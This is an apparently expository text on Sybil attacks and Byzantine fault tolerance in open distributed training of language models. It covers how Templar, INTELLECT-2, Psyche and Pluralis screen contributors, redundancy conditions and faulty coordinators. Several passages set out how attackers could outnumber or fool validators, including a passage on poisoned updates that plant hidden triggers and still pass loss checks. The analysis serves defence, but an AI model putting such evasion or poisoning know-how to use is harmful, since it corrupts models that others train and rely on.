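A code tolerates only a limited number of faulty workers, and on an open network one person can register as many different workers. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why this defeats redundancy. A system that sends the same task to several remote machines may be sending it to one owner several times.

Suppose 100 honest workers have joined a project and an attacker registers 50 more. If the coordinator forms groups of three at random, the attacker has a majority in about 26% of them. The coordinator would need 101 copies of each share to guarantee correction. The attacker can respond by registering another 50 workers, which may require almost no resources, because sending a made-up gradient takes no training.

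The coordinator can make creating false identities harder by asking each newcomer to prove that it has some scarce resource, such as computing power. Douceur showed that this protection is limited. If the weakest acceptable worker has one GPU, an attacker with 50 GPUs can pass as 50 workers. The coordinator also has to test everyone at once, or the attacker can reuse the same hardware for one identity after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since enough false members can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large system needs some central authority to confirm that its members are distinct.

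Robust aggregation has the same weakness. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that extra identities directly give an attacker more weight in the aggregate. The attacker can also vary each identity's update slightly so that the identities resemble separate honest workers. The paper's defence is a registry that rejects unauthorised identities.

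### How open projects screen strangers

Prime Intellect had volunteers generate only the text for INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning and computed the gradients on trusted machines. Generating the text took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training. The volunteers' software recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the finished text through the model in one pass, which was up to 100 times as fast as generating it, and checked that the fingerprints matched, allowing for rounding.

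The validators also checked that volunteers had worked on their assigned problems and had not cut their answers short. They examined a random sample of the files, and any volunteer whose file failed was penalised and removed. Because the validators compared each text with the model rather than with other volunteers' answers, an attacker would have gained little by outnumbering honest volunteers.

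Templar ran an open project on the Bittensor blockchain that let strangers contribute updates to a model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's screening system, Gauntlet, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with it. In each round, validators ran the loss test later used in *Covenant-72B* on five participants' updates. Scores from a single round were very noisy, so validators ranked participants over many rounds, and the 15 with the highest scores contributed to the model.

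Gauntlet discourages multiple identities by paying each participant in proportion to the square of how far its score exceeds the lowest score. If ten GPUs would score 10 above the lowest when working together but only 1 above it when working separately, one joint participant earns 100 units, while ten separate ones earn 10 in total. This deters people who want to be paid, but may not deter a saboteur who doesn't care about the money.

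Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour, and that one bad update can get through before its sender's score falls. They therefore scale all accepted updates to the same length before combining them, which is a simple form of robust aggregation. *Covenant-72B*, which also used Gauntlet to screen updates, scaled them relative to their median length.

In that run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 were accepted. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200 GPUs. An attacker would need nine accepted participants for a majority in an average round, which would take about 72 of these GPUs and updates good enough to be chosen. That is expensive for an individual but not for a large company or a government.

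Measuring the loss on ordinary text is also a weak defence against hidden triggers. The poisoned models of Souly and colleagues behaved normally when the trigger was absent, so an update that plants such a trigger could lower the loss and receive a good score.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a training network in which some participants repeat others' work and check that the results are similar enough. Psyche uses several measures of similarity because an attacker could fool any one of them. The company calls practical verification "still an open problem" and says it doesn't yet know how far an attacker could steer training through small changes that pass the check.

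Psyche's early runs avoided much of this risk by restricting who could join. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* says that the company would screen computing providers centrally during the test phase and open the network later. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* says that the first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche used 24 nodes in data centres.

In 2026, the company Pluralis trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters with help from 330 machines contributed by outsiders. According to *Agora*, a central service called the Authorizer tested each machine's speed and connection, checked that it was running unmodified software, and required its owner to log in. It then issued a short-lived signed pass, so Pluralis could exclude a machine by not renewing its pass. Logins make bans possible, but they can't prove that two accounts have different owners unless something outside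 the network confirms who the owners are.

### Data that may not be copied

In federated learning, the coordinator can't give one hospital's or phone user's records to another. Lagrange codes can hide data from the workers that receive it, but only when the function being computed is a polynomial. A dishonest hospital could also falsify its records before encoding them.

Without copies, the coordinator can tolerate faults exactly, meaning it can always find the best model for the honest parties, only if those parties' data are redundant enough. Gupta and Vaidya worked out the necessary and sufficient condition, 2f-redundancy, which *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) states for n parties of which up to f may be faulty. Within any group of n − f parties, the data of any n − 2f or more must lead to the same best model as the whole group's data.

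Suppose four parties want to find two numbers, a and b, and at most one party is faulty. Their data imply the following:

- Party 1: a = 2
- Party 2: b = 1
- Party 3: a + b = 3
- Party 4: a − b = 1

Any two of these equations give a = 2 and b = 1, so the condition holds for f = 1. If party 4 falsely reports a − b = 3, the other three still agree on the correct answer, and no other group of three agrees on any answer. The coordinator can therefore correct the error even though no party's data have been copied.

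Now suppose party 3 is honest but has different data, which imply a + b = 5. The least-squares compromise among parties 1, 2 and 3 is about a = 2.67 and b = 1.67. If party 4 lies by reporting a − b = 1, its report fits those of parties 1 and 2 perfectly. The coordinator can't tell whether party 4 is lying, in which case the correct answer is about a = 2.67 and b = 1.67, or party 3 is, in which case it is a = 2 and b = 1.

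*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) shows that 2f-redundancy is also necessary when parties communicate directly, without a coordinator.

Opinions differ on how often real data meet the condition. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) cites Gupta and Vaidya's view that such redundancy "occurs naturally" in many applications, including distributed learning. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* warns that noise makes it hard to achieve in practice. For example, if party 3's data implied a + b = 3.01, the parties' data would no longer agree exactly.

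A weaker condition allows the best models of the two groups to differ by up to ε. According to the survey, a deterministic algorithm can get close to the honest parties' best model if and only if this condition holds, with closeness also measured by ε. Sensors that measure the same object may come close to meeting the condition. Hospitals with different kinds of patients probably won't, and then some error from a dishonest party is unavoidable.

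A code that stores each share on 2f + 1 workers creates overlap by design, because every share still has a holder after any 2f workers are removed. This solution cannot be used in federated learning.

### Many steps between messages

Gradient codes rely on the full gradient being a sum of partial gradients computed at the same model. Projects that train over slow internet connections often give up this property to communicate less. In *Covenant-72B*, each participant started from the shared model, took 30 training steps on its own data, and sent the difference between its starting and final parameters. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that open projects have used this method for models with up to 8 billion and 72 billion parameters.

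In a small example, a model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5. The gradient is w − 4 on one share of the data and 2w on the other. Training on both shares uses the average of the two gradients.

| | w after one step | w after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on share 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on share 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two separate results | 1 | 1.5 |
| Trained on both shares together | 1 | 1.25 |

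After one step, averaging the separate results gives the same result as training on both shares together. In the second step, the separate runs compute their gradients at w = 2 and w = 0, while the joint run computes its gradient at w = 1, so the results no longer match.

A worker that holds two shares therefore can't train on both together and send the result as a coded combination of the two. It has to run 30 steps on each share separately, starting from the shared model each time, and then combine the finished updates. This works, but the code then protects whole updates and can no longer use the partial gradients inside them.

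The method of Hofmeister and colleagues, which halves a disputed sum until one example is left, fails for the same reason. A 30-step update is not a sum of separate contributions from single examples. A referee would first have to find the step at which the two workers' models began to differ, as Verde does.

Participants can still replicate whole updates and vote on them, but each check takes longer. Repeating one participant's update in *Covenant-72B* would occupy eight GPUs for about 20 minutes. The copies also need the same history, because each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values to save bandwidth and added most of what it had left out to its next update. Two honest participants with the same data and the same starting model would send different updates if they had worked on different data in earlier rounds. Replicas would have to work on the same data for the whole run, or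 pass on the values they had carried over from earlier updates.

In some systems, honest workers don't start from the same model. Pluralis's workers each update their own copy of part of the model, and every 20 steps they average 5% of its parameters, so a given parameter is averaged only once in 400 steps. Two honest workers that receive the same example will therefore usually return slightly different gradients, and a majority vote that requires exact matches would fail even when no worker is faulty. Lidin and colleagues let participants' models drift apart in an early version of Gauntlet, but returned to a single shared model because validators struggled to tell whether a difference in loss came from the update or from the drift.

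### A faulty coordinator

Suppose the workers' messages decode correctly to 21, but a memory fault turns the coordinator's result into 2,100. Every worker receives the same wrong model. In the next step, honest workers compute that model's gradients correctly, so their copies match and voting does not reveal the fault.

Several coordinators could decode the messages separately, and the workers could accept the majority result. This requires all the coordinators to receive the same messages. A dishonest worker could send each coordinator a different vector, and honest coordinators might then return different results.

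The Templar runs avoid much of this problem. Each participant uploads its updates to online storage that all the others can read, and combines the accepted updates itself. A mistake in one participant's sum therefore affects only its own copy of the model. Validators in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could detect such a mistake because every participant also sent them a few of its parameters each round.

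Somebody still has to decide which updates to accept. In that run, the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of accepted participants and the saved models that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could decentralise both tasks.

In Psyche, a program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and provides the random numbers for assigning data. Many machines run the program and must agree on its results, so a fault in one machine does little harm. The training results are far too large for the blockchain, so participants send them directly to each other without its protection.

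Pluralis instead trusts only its own machines to average the workers' parameters, mainly because a volunteer might disconnect halfway through. Each machine handles one slice of the parameters, so if it miscalculated, every worker that received the slice would get the same wrong values.

INTELLECT-2's volunteers checked each new version of the model they downloaded against a hash from the trusted training machines. This check would expose a damaged download, but not an error the training machines had made in computing the model, because the hash would still match.

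Whoever controls the coordinator also chooses the training data and the loss function. If that person trains a model for a harmful purpose, honest workers will compute the gradients correctly and the code will recover them exactly.
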